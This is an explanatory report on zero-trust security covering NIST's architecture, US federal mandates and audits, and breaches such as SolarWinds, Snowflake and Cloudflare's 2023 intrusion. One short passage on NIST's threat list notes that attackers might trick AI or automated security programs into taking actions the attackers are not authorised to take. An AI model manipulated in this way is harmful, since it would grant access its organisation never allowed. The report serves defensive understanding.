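At about the time Google began planning BeyondCorp, Kindervag, an analyst at the technology research and advisory company Forrester, named the wider idea "zero trust". In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) argued that companies should treat all traffic as untrusted instead of dividing their networks into trusted and untrusted ones. The title refers to the old joke about networks with a crunchy shell and a soft centre, which Cheswick had used in 1990. In 2020 NIST published a detailed description of zero trust, and the US government soon required its agencies to adopt it.

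### Kindervag's network-centred version

Kindervag's main example was an insider. In 1999 and 2000, Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, which gave him the passwords of the company's clients. A criminal gang offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left in 2000, but the gang kept downloading reports until 2002 with a laptop he had set up for them, and stole about 30,000 identities. The credit bureaus never noticed the theft, which Ford's lending business discovered from its bills and customers' complaints. A firewall would have been little help because the passwords were genuine.

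Kindervag made three recommendations. Companies should secure every connection wherever it comes from, which would often mean encrypting internal traffic too. They should give people only the access their jobs require, a rule known as least privilege. And they should inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic. He thought it easier to reconstruct what people were doing from network traffic than to monitor hundreds or thousands of applications individually.

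Two months later Kindervag (2010), in *Build Security Into Your Network's DNA*, proposed a device called the segmentation gateway. It would combine a firewall, intrusion prevention, access control and encryption in one fast machine at the centre of the network. Similar resources would share a zone, and traffic between zones would have to pass through the gateway. For example, if the gateway admitted only web traffic to a zone of web servers, requests from other zones could not reach a database that an administrator put there by mistake. The gateway would also copy all the traffic it handled to a separate zone for analysis. Kindervag admitted that nobody could yet buy such a network.

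BeyondCorp starts from the user and the device, whereas Kindervag's design starts from the traffic. Kindervag doubted that security could rely heavily on identity, which he called "ultimately unknowable" in computer systems, because addresses are easy to copy and a gunman can force someone to reveal a password. Google addressed this problem by combining a device certificate with a second factor, which makes impersonation harder but does not make identity certain. The two designs overlap, since Kindervag's gateway also controlled access. But a gateway at the centre of a company's network does little to protect an employee using a cloud service from a café.

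Kindervag's recommendations are also in tension, since a gateway cannot inspect encrypted traffic unless it holds the keys or is one end of the connection.

### The claim for 1994

Fishburn's *Zero Trust* credits the computer scientist Stephen Marsh with coining the term in 1994, while *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), from ISC2, an association of security professionals, credits Kindervag, as is usual. Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis does use the phrase, but with a different meaning. Marsh wanted software agents to decide when to cooperate, and scored one agent's trust in another on a scale from −1 (complete distrust) up to but not including 1 (blind trust). Zero trust was the score an agent might give a stranger. Marsh distinguished it from distrust, which requires some knowledge of the other party.

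Marsh used the term "zero trust" before Kindervag applied it to company networks. In *Trustless Systems*, a 2021 eCampusOntario textbook chapter, Marsh claims to have identified zero trust as "a special thing" in the thesis but credits Kindervag with advancing it as a security practice.

### NIST's definition and its seven tenets

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, August 2020) is broader than either Kindervag's design or Google's. It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation regards as already compromised. A zero trust architecture is an organisation's plan for applying those ideas, including policies and procedures as well as equipment.

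They set out seven tenets, which in plain words are:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect. This can include employees' own phones if they can reach company systems.
2. Secure all communication, and ask as much of a request from the office network as of one from outside.
3. Grant access to one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges the task needs. Access to one resource does not carry over to another.
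4. Decide by a policy that takes account of current facts, such as who is asking, the state of the device, the time and any unusual behaviour.
5. Monitor the security of every device, and trust none of them automatically.
6. Authenticate and authorise before giving access, and repeat the checks during the session when policy requires it.
7. Collect as much information as possible about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve security.

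Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. Their wording also allows some leeway, since the definition refers to each request but the third tenet refers to each session, and the check may have happened "sometime recently" rather than immediately before the session. Google's rule is stricter because it requires a check for every request.

### How the decision works

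In NIST's model, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which instructs the enforcement point to open or close the connection. At Google, the Access Control Engine serves as the policy engine, and the access proxy is the enforcement point. These components should exchange instructions over a channel that ordinary users and applications cannot reach, so that an intruder on an office computer cannot send the enforcement point a forged approval.

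Rose and colleagues describe two ways for the engine to decide. It can require a request to meet every item on a list, as BeyondCorp largely does, or it can add up a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a company uses this formula, in which each factor is 1 if satisfactory and 0 if not:

score = 0.5 × login + 0.3 × device + 0.2 × behaviour

The threshold for the accounting system is 0.75. An accountant logs in correctly on a patched laptop, but at three in the morning from an unfamiliar place. The score is 0.8, so the engine allows the request. A colleague at the usual desk at the usual time has an unpatched laptop, scores 0.7 and is refused. A list requiring all three factors would have refused both. Scores are more flexible, but someone has to choose the weights, and a strong result on one factor can hide a warning from another.

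The engine can also evaluate each request alone or compare it with the user's history. Rose and colleagues imagine a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the officer's account suddenly opens more than 100, an engine that keeps a history can raise an alert, while one that evaluates each request separately would treat them all as permitted. Both kinds of engine might miss a thief who took only 30 records a day.

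### The implicit trust zone

An enforcement point can check only the traffic that passes through it. Rose and colleagues call the area behind it the implicit trust zone and compare it to an airport's departure area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted equally. If a passenger has smuggled something through, the checkpoint cannot detect it afterward.

NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" (2020) recommends moving checks closer to each resource to make the implicit trust zone, the area behind an enforcement point where traffic is not checked again, as small as possible. If a company puts one enforcement point in front of 20 databases, an intruder who gets past it may be able to move among all 20. With a separate enforcement point for each database, the intruder has to pass a new check to reach each one, but the company has to configure and maintain 20 enforcement points.

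NIST describes three approaches to building a zero-trust architecture and expects a full one to use elements of each. In the identity approach, access depends mainly on who is asking. Any device may join the network, but only authorized users can reach the resources. This works well with cloud services, where a company often can't install its own equipment, but it lets an intruder on the network look for targets or flood them with traffic.

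Microsegmentation puts a gateway in front of each resource or small group of resources, or uses software on the machines. It is the closest of the three approaches to Kindervag's proposal, and the software version resembles Bellovin's distributed firewall. Microsegmentation still needs an identity management system. Ordinary packet filters could perform some of these functions, but Rose and colleagues consider them a very poor choice because they are expensive to administer and slow to change.

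The third approach is the software-defined perimeter. The policy administrator acts as a network controller and creates a path between a user and a resource only after the engine approves it. Until then the resource may be invisible to the user. Network-based approaches can also cut off equipment that staff installed without telling anyone, because no policy covers it. Google had found many unreported programs on its own network.

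### One request under two deployment models

The same policy can give different protection depending on where the enforcement point is. Suppose a personnel officer with a company laptop wants to open an employee's record.

In NIST's agent and gateway model, the enforcement point is split between software on the laptop, called an agent, and a gateway directly in front of the database:

1. The agent intercepts the request and sends it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
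2. The engine checks the officer's rights and the laptop's condition.
3. If the engine approves, the administrator sends the agent and the gateway what they need to connect, such as an address and a session key.
4. The agent and the gateway open an encrypted connection, and the officer reads the record.
5. The administrator closes the connection when the work is finished, or earlier if the session times out or the officer fails a repeated check.

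In the portal model, the laptop has no agent. The officer opens a web portal, which collects what it can about the user and the laptop and requests a decision in the same way. If the engine approves, the portal relays the officer's request to the database.

| | Agent and gateway | Portal |
|---|---|---|
| What the engine can learn about the laptop | Its condition, including changes between sessions | What the portal can detect while the laptop is connected |
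| An outside consultant's own laptop | Cannot connect without the agent | Can connect if policy allows |
| Implicit trust zone | The database | Everything behind the portal, which may be several systems |
| What an outsider can attack | Little, if the gateway ignores unapproved connections | The portal, which outsiders can find and try to overload |

If the laptop picks up malware overnight, the agent model may let the company detect it before the officer's next request. With the portal, the company may not detect it at all. However, the portal suits a project shared by two organisations, since neither has to install software on the other's machines.

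NIST describes two more variations. One puts the gateway at the edge of a data centre, for old systems that cannot work with a gateway of their own, which makes the implicit trust zone larger. The other runs approved applications on the device in a sandbox, a restricted environment cut off from other programs, and the enforcement point blocks requests from anything outside it. This may protect an approved application on an infected laptop, but the company has to maintain and secure every sandbox.

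### NIST's own list of threats

Rose and colleagues list seven threats to zero-trust architecture. The most direct is an attack on the policy engine or policy administrator, the components that decide on and carry out access requests. Whoever controls them can approve any request, and a staff member with access to the rules can cause the same damage by mistake. Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every change. An attacker who cannot take over these components may still overload them or cut them off, which would stop everyone from working. Running copies in several places reduces this risk, but a fault at a cloud provider could still stop an entire organisation.

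Stolen credentials also remain useful, but only for reaching what their owner is allowed to access, so Rose and colleagues expect attackers to concentrate on accounts with access to what they want. Collecting all the information the seventh tenet calls for creates a new target, because attackers could use the policy database to identify those accounts and stored records of network traffic to learn how the organisation's systems fit together.

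NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" (SP 800-207) also concedes that much, possibly most, of an organisation's network traffic may be unreadable to its monitoring tools. The organisation then can't meet Kindervag's demand to inspect everything, but it can still examine who connected to whom and when. The paper suggests using machine learning to spot suspicious patterns in this information.

The two remaining threats come from suppliers and from software agents. If products exchange data in proprietary formats, an organisation may be unable to leave a supplier that has a security failure. Organisations had also begun to let AI and other automated programs manage parts of their security. In 2020 Rose and colleagues considered it an open question how these programs should prove their identity. They warned that an attacker might trick such a program into taking an action the attacker was not authorised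 to take. An attacker might also steal the program's credentials, which might be only a single key where a human administrator would need two factors.

### The US mandates

The US government had earlier made perimeter security official policy. Its Trusted Internet Connections programme required agencies to consolidate and monitor their external connections, and its first two versions treated the internal network as trusted. A third version accommodated cloud services and mobile devices and let agencies place controls at several points.

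Executive Order 14028, issued in May 2021, gave federal agencies 60 days to plan a zero trust architecture, according to GovWin's market analysis *OMB Puts Federal Agencies on the Path to Zero Trust Cybersecurity* (2022). The deadline was short given that, only nine months earlier, Rose and colleagues had surveyed the available products and judged them not mature enough for widespread adoption.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and management, published a draft strategy in September 2021 and the final version early in 2022 as memorandum M-22-09. The *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* required agencies to meet specific security standards by the end of the 2024 fiscal year, on 30 September 2024, but aimed only for "a shared baseline of early zero trust maturity". GovWin noted that until the 2024 budget, agencies would have to find the money themselves or apply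 to a modernisation fund. New budget money could therefore help only in the final year.

CISA's draft maturity model gave agencies a way to track progress. As Okta (2023) summarises it, the model covered identity, devices, networks, applications and data, and graded each as traditional, advanced or optimal. For authentication, Okta's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) describes a progression from passwords with some use of a second factor, to second factors across the agency, to continuous identity checks. Okta sells identity services, so it had an interest in putting identity first. CISA's second version, in April 2023, added an "initial" stage between traditional and advanced. The stages record which controls an agency has installed, so an agency could move up without evidence of fewer break-ins.

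NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. The Defense Department published its own zero-trust strategy in November 2022 and set a deadline of 30 September 2027, the end of the fiscal year, for reaching its target level. As of December 2026, the civilian deadline is more than two years past.

Neither date fits easily with NIST's own expectations. Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run zero trust alongside perimeter security for an indefinite period. They advised organisations to list all their users, devices and business processes first, then move one low-risk process at a time. New rules would at first mostly record violations without blocking them. Google had worked in much the same way and took about twelve years.

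### What NIST built in its laboratory

Organisations also needed to know whether products from different companies could work together. In 2020 Rose and colleagues had found that no vendor sold a complete zero trust system and that vendors too often connected their products through interfaces that one company could change at will.

*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 1800-35; Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes a large practical test. NIST worked with 24 technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, to build 19 example systems from commercial products. The project began with identity-based designs and later added microsegmentation and software-defined perimeters. The team published the configurations so that others could copy them.

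The team demonstrated the systems on eight kinds of task, including discovering what was on the network, admitting employees, partners and guests, responding to changes in confidence about a user or device, and controlling connections between services. The demonstrations are good evidence that an organisation can assemble a working system from products on the market, which had been in doubt five years earlier.

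The demonstrations tested whether the systems handled requests as intended in a laboratory, without thousands of employees, forgotten programs or an intruder who had months to work. They could not measure how much harm such a system prevents. That would require a record of an organisation's break-ins before and after adoption, or a comparison with similar organisations that had kept their old networks. Borchert and colleagues nevertheless attribute the growing use of zero trust to its "effectiveness against both internal and external threats". Many of the report's authors came from the companies whose products were used in the systems, although NIST states that naming a product does not mean endorsing it.

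### Whether the term still means anything

Critics complain that "zero trust" has become a sales label vendors can attach to almost any security product. Commercial interest was present from the beginning. Kindervag named Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and three other companies whose products were "poised to function as segmentation gateways", and urged customers to include zero trust in every request for bids on network or security equipment. Palo Alto Networks has since hosted both of Kindervag's reports on its website.

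NIST's account gives the critics some support. Rose and colleagues found in 2020 that the industry had not agreed on common terms, which made it hard for agencies to specify what they wanted to buy. Some of the promises also went beyond the evidence. Forrester's *Zero Trust security* presents zero trust as a rare case in which better security does not reduce convenience, but Rose and colleagues warn that repeated login checks can make systems harder to use, and they found no rigorous study of how people work under zero trust.

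Defenders can reply that NIST's text is specific enough to test a product against. A buyer considering a "zero trust" VPN, for example, can connect a laptop, get approval for one server and try to reach a second. If the second server accepts the connection without separate authorisation, the setup violates NIST's third tenet. The buyer can then check whether any server is reachable without going through the enforcement point, and NIST's network requirements rule out such access for nearly all resources. Rose and colleagues also suggest questions for vendors, such as whether the product needs software on every device, works with on-premises systems and logs what users do, and which protocols it supports.

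This reply works better against false claims than vague ones. A buyer can show that a product lets users move freely after one login, but NIST sets no maximum size for an implicit trust zone and no minimum frequency for repeating checks. If a product puts one gateway in front of 50 servers, the vendor can call those servers an enclave, which NIST allows. NIST also defines zero trust architecture as an organisation's whole plan, so a product can supply only part of one. The VPN in the example might pass every test in the buyer's trial and then give every employee access to every server because the buyer's policy allows it.

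## What zero trust prevented and what it did not, 2018 to 2026

A good test of zero trust would compare organisations that had adopted it with similar ones that had not, and count the break-ins in each group over the same period. The groups would need to match in size, industry and security spending, since a company that can afford to rebuild its network can probably also afford to patch its servers. For each break-in, the researchers would record how many machines, accounts and files the intruder could reach, because zero trust is meant to limit what an intruder can reach as well as reduce the number of intrusions.

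Nobody appears to have published a study of what zero trust prevented and what it did not between 2018 and 2026. Peer-reviewed papers on zero trust mostly propose designs, review earlier papers or test a design in a laboratory.

A large insurer has enough customers to test whether zero trust reduces cyber claims. At-Bay (2026), a US insurer that covers cyber attacks, analysed over 6,500 claims from about 100,000 policy years, or roughly 6.5 claims a year for every 100 customers. If zero trust halved that rate, a one-year study with about 700 organisations in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. If it cut the rate by only a fifth, the study would need about 5,100 in each group, which a large insurer could still supply. But the insurer would first have to decide which customers counted as having zero trust, and NIST's definition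 gives no threshold. It would also need to know how far each intruder got, which victims seldom publish and sometimes cannot reconstruct.

The available evidence is weaker. It consists of audits, surveys, insurance data and accounts of individual attacks.

### Audits of US agencies

Auditors have examined US agencies' plans and controls rather than their break-ins. These auditors are publicly funded and do not sell security products.

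The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed planning at 22 civilian agencies in *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026). By August 2026, almost two years after the civilian deadline, only five had plans that addressed all the guidance GAO had selected. Bracken (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, names them as the departments of Transportation, Labor and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration. The headline overstates the result, because an agency with a complete plan may not have finished carrying it out. Thirteen of the 22 had fully documented the maturity of their most important systems, six had partly done so, and three had not. Officials blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things.

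Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, have looked more closely at individual agencies. The 2022 federal strategy set 19 tasks for completion by 30 September 2024. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA’s Zero Trust Architecture* (2025) describes four of them as complete or delivered by August 2024. NASA expected to finish some of the others years late:

| Task | NASA's expected completion |
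|---|---|
| Check the device as well as the user when granting access | July to September 2027 |
| Stop requiring special characters and regular password changes | July to September 2028 |
| Require staff to log in by a method that resists phishing | January to March 2029 |
| Plan how to isolate applications from one another | July to September 2029 |

NASA had started work on its corporate systems but not on its mission systems. Its mission divisions and field centres ran 48.7 per cent of its desktops, laptops and servers. NASA also had no inventory of its outdated systems, some of which might never support the new controls. The auditors thought these controls were probably too risky for Voyager 1, a spacecraft launched in 1977. NASA had budgeted about $211 million for the corporate work through 2029, with no special funding for the mandate, and did not know what the rest of the work would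 cost.

*The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing Zero Trust Data Principles* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found that the IRS had brought 41 of its 187 data stores into its central inventory by October 2025. The IRS had also cancelled further work on encrypting its systems because the Treasury's priorities had changed, which left 126 unencrypted. Officials later said they planned to resume the work. At two sites, staff let the auditors into restricted areas without signing the log. The IRS had also failed to change the combinations on cabinets that held the cards for logging in to its encryption-key servers.

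The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a small agency, was still at the two lowest of CISA's four maturity levels 19 months after the deadline, according to the CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the CPSC’s Zero Trust Implementation* (2026). But the accounting firm that the inspector general hired issued no adverse findings and considered the agency on course.

The Defense Department has until September 2027 to reach zero trust compliance. In February 2025 it was 14% of the way there (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance*, 2025). DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (2025) later checked 11 of the department's 45 component plans and found seven of them complete. The department had not finished its policies for weapon systems or for the equipment that runs its physical operations. GAO also found that four of 24 major defense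 business systems had no plan to meet the 2027 deadline.

In November 2026, Stone and Satter (2026) reported in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* a break-in that could expose tactical, personnel and logistics data. Bernstein (2026) linked it to the approaching deadline in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* and cited experts who consider zero trust a moving target. Until investigators publish how the hackers got in and how far they went, the breach is not evidence for or against zero trust.

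### Surveys and insurance claims

The best-known adoption figure comes from a survey by Gartner, which sells research and advice to technology managers. Gartner (2024) announced that 63 per cent of organisations worldwide had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy. It had questioned 303 security leaders in late 2023, all from organisations that had adopted zero trust or planned to. If the 63 per cent is a share of those 303, it leaves out every organisation with no interest in zero trust. If it comes from a larger group that Gartner questioned first, the announcement does not give that group's size. The announcement also paraphrases the questions, so it is unclear what counted as partial implementation.

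According to the survey, zero trust covered half or less of most organisations' systems and reduced their overall risk by a quarter or less. Sixteen per cent expected it to cover at least three-quarters of their systems, and 11 per cent expected less than a tenth. These figures are managers' estimates, but the managers had little reason to understate a project they were running. More than half said they were pursuing zero trust mainly because it was cited as industry best practice.

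Later surveys had similar results. Woollacott's *Research shows the financial benefits of implementing zero trust* reports a survey by AlgoSec, which sells network security software. More than half of the organisations were fully or partly implementing zero trust, and a fifth were still learning about it. Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice* describes a survey of 275 US federal technology and security leaders by Market Connections and GovExec. Only 13 per cent enforced security policy consistently across their devices, applications, cloud services and AI agents.

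Insurance data comes closer to measuring harm. Zscaler, which sells zero trust services, announced a study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan in *Zero Trust Security Reduces Cyber Insurance Claims* (2025). The broker's analysts reviewed past incidents one by one and judged that zero trust might have prevented up to 31 per cent of them, provided that the companies had also followed good basic security practice. They judged that zero trust could not have mitigated another 23 per cent, which leaves nearly half the incidents in neither group.

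The 31 per cent is an upper estimate of what might have happened if every organisation had deployed zero trust widely. It is not based on a comparison of companies with and without zero trust. The study puts the possible saving in US insured losses at up to $2.3 billion a year. Its estimates of $123 billion for the whole US economy, more than 50 times as much, and $465 billion worldwide also depend on Marsh McLennan's view of total cyber losses. Zscaler put the worldwide figure in its headline.

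At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* reports that customers running VPN equipment on their own premises were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud VPN or no VPN. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools* gives the sample as about 40,000 US customers. Customers with Cisco or Citrix VPNs had 6.8 times the risk of customers without such devices.

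Those differences are large and come from actual claims. But a company with no VPN may have no remote staff, and a cloud VPN may still let users move freely through the network once they connect. Companies that run their own VPN equipment may also have more old systems of every kind, which would raise their risk whatever VPN they used. At-Bay sells security services as well as insurance, so it may gain when customers replace their equipment.

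Much of the harm in At-Bay's data has little to do with how a network grants access. According to At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026), 52 per cent of claims began with an email. An accountant who receives a false invoice by email can pass every access check and still be tricked into paying it.

### Attacks through VPN appliances

A VPN gateway has to accept connections from the internet, so anyone online may be able to exploit a flaw in its software. In January 2024, attackers were exploiting two flaws in Ivanti VPN appliances that together let an outsider run commands on them without logging in. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the appliances, and it later took two of its own systems offline after intruders entered through Ivanti products.

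In 2025 the ransomware group Akira concentrated on SonicWall, another maker of firewalls and VPN equipment. SC Media reports that Akira's attacks on SonicWall devices rose 300 per cent in the third quarter, an increase linked to a flaw that security researchers had catalogued the year before. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that, in the ransomware claims where At-Bay could identify how the attackers got in, they had used a VPN in 38 per cent of cases in 2023, 66 per cent in 2024 and 73 per cent in 2025. The frequency of ransomware claims was stable between 2024 and 2025, so attackers seem to have shifted further towards VPNs that year without succeeding much more often.

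Zero trust as NIST defines it would not have removed the flaws. An access proxy also faces the internet, and its software can have flaws too. Zero trust could have limited the next stage of the attack, because an intruder who reaches the internal network gains much less if each system checks who is connecting to it.

This protection weakens if the appliance handles passwords that the intruder can collect and use elsewhere. It fails if the appliance is the enforcement point, because the intruder can then pass requests to everything behind it.

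### Attacks on the identity system

Per-request checks depend on genuine proof of identity. The identity provider signs each token it issues with a secret key, and other services rely on that signature. Anyone who steals the key can create a valid token for any user and mark the second-factor check as passed.

Attackers used this method in the SolarWinds operation, which came to light in December 2020. The US government attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers hid a backdoor in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers went further into the networks of a much smaller number, including several federal agencies. At some of these, they moved from the Orion server to the organisation's sign-on server, stole its signing key and forged tokens that gave them access to the organisation's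 cloud email.

Zero trust could have limited this attack before the attackers reached the key. If an Orion server may contact only the machines it manages, a backdoor on it cannot easily receive instructions from outside. Narrow administrator rights could also have kept the attackers away from the sign-on server. Once they had the key, checking every request would have made little difference, because the forged tokens would have passed each time. A separate device check like Google's might still have stopped them if it did not depend on the same key. Four months before the attack was discovered, Rose and colleagues had warned of attacks on the components that decide access.

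In 2023 attackers obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's software made business email accept tokens signed with it as well. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that attackers linked to China had read mail at 22 organisations, including that of senior US officials. Microsoft had not established how they got the key. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the Board's finding that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The Board blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called its security culture inadequate.

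A customer's own zero trust programme would have done almost nothing to prevent this theft, since Microsoft both issued and checked the tokens, but it could have helped detect the intrusion. The State Department noticed it in its mail-access logs, the kind of record that NIST's seventh tenet recommends collecting, although the attackers were already reading mail by then.

Microsoft could have stopped the forged tokens by applying least privilege to the key itself, retiring it on schedule and accepting it only for the consumer accounts it was meant to serve.

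### Stolen passwords at Snowflake's customers

In 2024, attackers used stolen passwords to log in to the accounts of Snowflake's customers. Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies, whose staff log in over the internet. Malware on the computers of employees and contractors had stolen the passwords, in some cases years earlier. The passwords still worked, and the accounts did not require a second factor. Snowflake and Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that investigated, notified about 165 organisations that attackers might have reached their data. Mandiant found no evidence that the attackers had broken into Snowflake's own systems.

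A strict version of zero trust would have stopped most of these Snowflake logins. The thieves had passwords but not second factors, and a device check would have rejected their computers. But NIST expects a second factor for "some or all" resources, so a company could leave it off its Snowflake account and still claim to follow the standard.

Restricting logins to approved network addresses, an old perimeter control, would also have worked. Snowflake offered this option, but the affected customers generally had not used it. They had neither a perimeter nor zero trust, because they had moved their data outside the firewall and protected it with only a password.

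### Where zero trust reportedly worked

Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites and sells zero trust products, published a detailed account of an intrusion that it says zero trust contained. The intrusion began with an attack on Okta, Cloudflare's identity provider. Cloudflare reported at the time that intruders had used a token taken from Okta to enter its systems in October 2023. Cloudflare meant to replace every credential exposed in the Okta attack, but it missed four out of thousands because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

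Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, describe what the intruders did with them:

1. On 14 November they tried to log in to Cloudflare's sign-on system and its customer dashboard. Both refused them.
2. On 15 November they presented a stolen service token, which Cloudflare's gateway accepted. They then used a stolen service account, one that belongs to a program rather than a person, to enter the internal wiki and bug tracker.
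3. On 16 November they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so that they could return if Cloudflare disabled the stolen one.
4. On 22 November they installed remote-control software on the server that ran these tools. Over the next day they copied 76 collections of source code to it. They also tried to reach a server in an unopened data centre in São Paulo, and failed.
5. On 23 November they added the stolen service account to an administrators' group. An automatic alert followed two minutes later, and staff disabled the account 35 minutes after that.

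Prince and colleagues say that the intruders tried to get into many other systems and that access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys kept them out. CrowdStrike, the security company Cloudflare brought in to investigate, found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. This is good evidence that a stolen credential did not give access to the whole network, the way the administrator's credential had at Maersk.

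It is less clear how much credit zero trust deserves, since firewall rules are also part of the older model. The gateway checked the intruders' token and let them in because the token was genuine, and programs that use such tokens cannot touch a physical key to prove their identity. No one noticed the intruders for more than a week after that.

The intruders opened 36 of about two million bug reports and 202 of 194,100 wiki pages, but those figures reflect what they searched for. The stolen account had administrator rights over the bug tracker, so they could presumably have read far more of it. The intrusion exposed at least all the tools they had entered. To contain it, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, rebuilt and restarted every machine in its global network, and sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers for inspection.

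Google, which had more than 85,000 employees, told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that it had had no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts since it began requiring physical security keys in early 2017. A security key signs a challenge that includes the address of the website requesting the signature. If an employee logs in to a fake site, the signed challenge contains the fake address, so the real site rejects it. One-time codes lack this protection, because an employee can read one aloud to a thief or type it into the wrong page.

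The figure comes from Google, which began selling security keys that same year, and it does not include the number of takeovers before 2017. Two attacks in 2022 allow a rough comparison. Fraudsters sent text messages to staff at the communications company Twilio and at Cloudflare, directing them to fake login pages. Employees at both companies entered their passwords. The attackers reached customer data at Twilio but could not complete the login at Cloudflare, which required physical keys.

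Two companies are a very small sample, and one of them sells security, but the outcome fits how security keys work. The keys address one part of zero trust, proof of the user's identity, and do not protect against a stolen signing key or a flaw in a VPN appliance. They will probably stop most password phishing, and narrow access will probably limit what an intruder can do with one ordinary credential. The evidence is not enough to estimate how much harm zero trust as a whole prevents.

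## What the perimeter model and zero trust have in common

Zero trust kept nearly all of the perimeter model's mechanisms and moved many of them closer to the applications and data they protect. The only thing it clearly dropped is the idea that being on the internal network is enough to show that someone can be trusted. Cloudflare credited firewall rules, access controls and security keys with containing its 2023 intrusion, and most organisations that adopt zero trust rely on a similar mixture.

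| Mechanism | Perimeter model | Zero trust | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Firewall at the edge of the network | Access proxy or gateway in front of one application or a group | Moved closer |
| Deny by default | Applies to traffic crossing the boundary | Applies to internal requests too | Kept and extended |
| Central policy | One rule list, enforced in one place | One policy, enforced in many places | Kept; enforcement moved closer |
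| Segmentation | A few large zones | Many small zones, sometimes a single server | Moved closer |
| Logging | Records of traffic at the gateway | Records of each request, plus reports from the machines themselves | Moved closer |
| Least privilege | Strict for outsiders, loose for insiders | Meant to apply to every user, device and program | Kept and extended |
| Encryption | Often ends at the VPN gateway | Continues to the application, sometimes by way of a proxy | Moved closer |
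| Network location | Enough for much internal access | One fact among several | Dropped as sufficient proof |

### What moved and what stayed

Cheswick and Bellovin wanted all traffic to pass through the firewall and only authorised traffic to get past it. Rose and colleagues ask for nearly the same thing. All of an organisation's business traffic should pass through "one or more" enforcement points, and a resource should accept a connection only from a client that has proved its identity and has permission. The main difference is that there can now be many such points.

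The deny-by-default rule is much more useful when there are more gateways. Suppose a company runs 100 virtual machines in four zones of 25. Of the 4,950 pairs of machines, 1,200 are within a single zone. Traffic within those pairs doesn't pass through a firewall between the zones, so the firewall can't block it. In a 2022 column for The Register, Peterson and Davie, who write textbooks on computer networks, say that in 2014 VMware's distributed firewall could block traffic between any two virtual machines, even in the same zone, unless an operator had allowed it.

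This is closer to what the word "firewall" first meant. As Spencer and Pizio explain, it was a wall that confined a fire to one part of a building, such as the kitchen. The network firewall was supposed to keep the fire out of the building.

Central policy survived because operators valued it. Peterson and Davie write that they were initially unimpressed by firewalls because they had learned that good network design puts functions in the end systems. They later recognised that firewalls appealed to operators who had to secure a network after someone else had built it, because a firewall gave them a single point of control. Newer designs keep the single policy but enforce it near the endpoints, as Bellovin proposed in 1999.

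Logging had to move because, when machines encrypt their internal traffic, a device in the middle of the network can see which machines are communicating but can't read the contents. Bellovin, in lecture slides from 2023, concludes that the machines at each end must do most of the intrusion detection. He gives the example of Chelsea Manning, who downloaded large numbers of classified documents, and asks why the document server did not detect it. Checking the user's identity would not have raised an alarm, since Manning was an insider, but checking the quantity of downloads might have.

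Location can still affect access decisions under zero trust, but users have to prove who they are wherever they connect from. Rose and colleagues allow a policy to refuse requests from overseas addresses, or to grant only partial access from certain networks. Zero trust drops two of the four perimeter assumptions, that insiders are safe and that location shows who someone is. It keeps the other two in a new form, since it still needs all traffic to pass through an enforcement point and still needs that point to evaluate the traffic correctly.

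### The argument that zero trust is a new model

Spencer and Pizio see the move away from the perimeter as a shift in the logic of security, not only in equipment. Perimeter security enclosed a space and treated the people and things inside as similarly valuable and trustworthy, while the Jericho Forum started from the value of particular assets. Spencer and Pizio add that the perimeter's advocates were less naive than critics later claimed. A 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, had already discussed the worry that firewalls gave a false sense of security.

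The unit of decision also changed, from the connection to the request. Suppose an engineer's browser connects to the code review site at 10:00, and at 10:05 the laptop's antivirus software reports an infection. A packet filter that approved the connection at 10:00 keeps passing its packets. An access proxy checks each request, so it can refuse the one the engineer makes at 10:10. It can also let the engineer read a page but not change it, even though both requests use the same connection.

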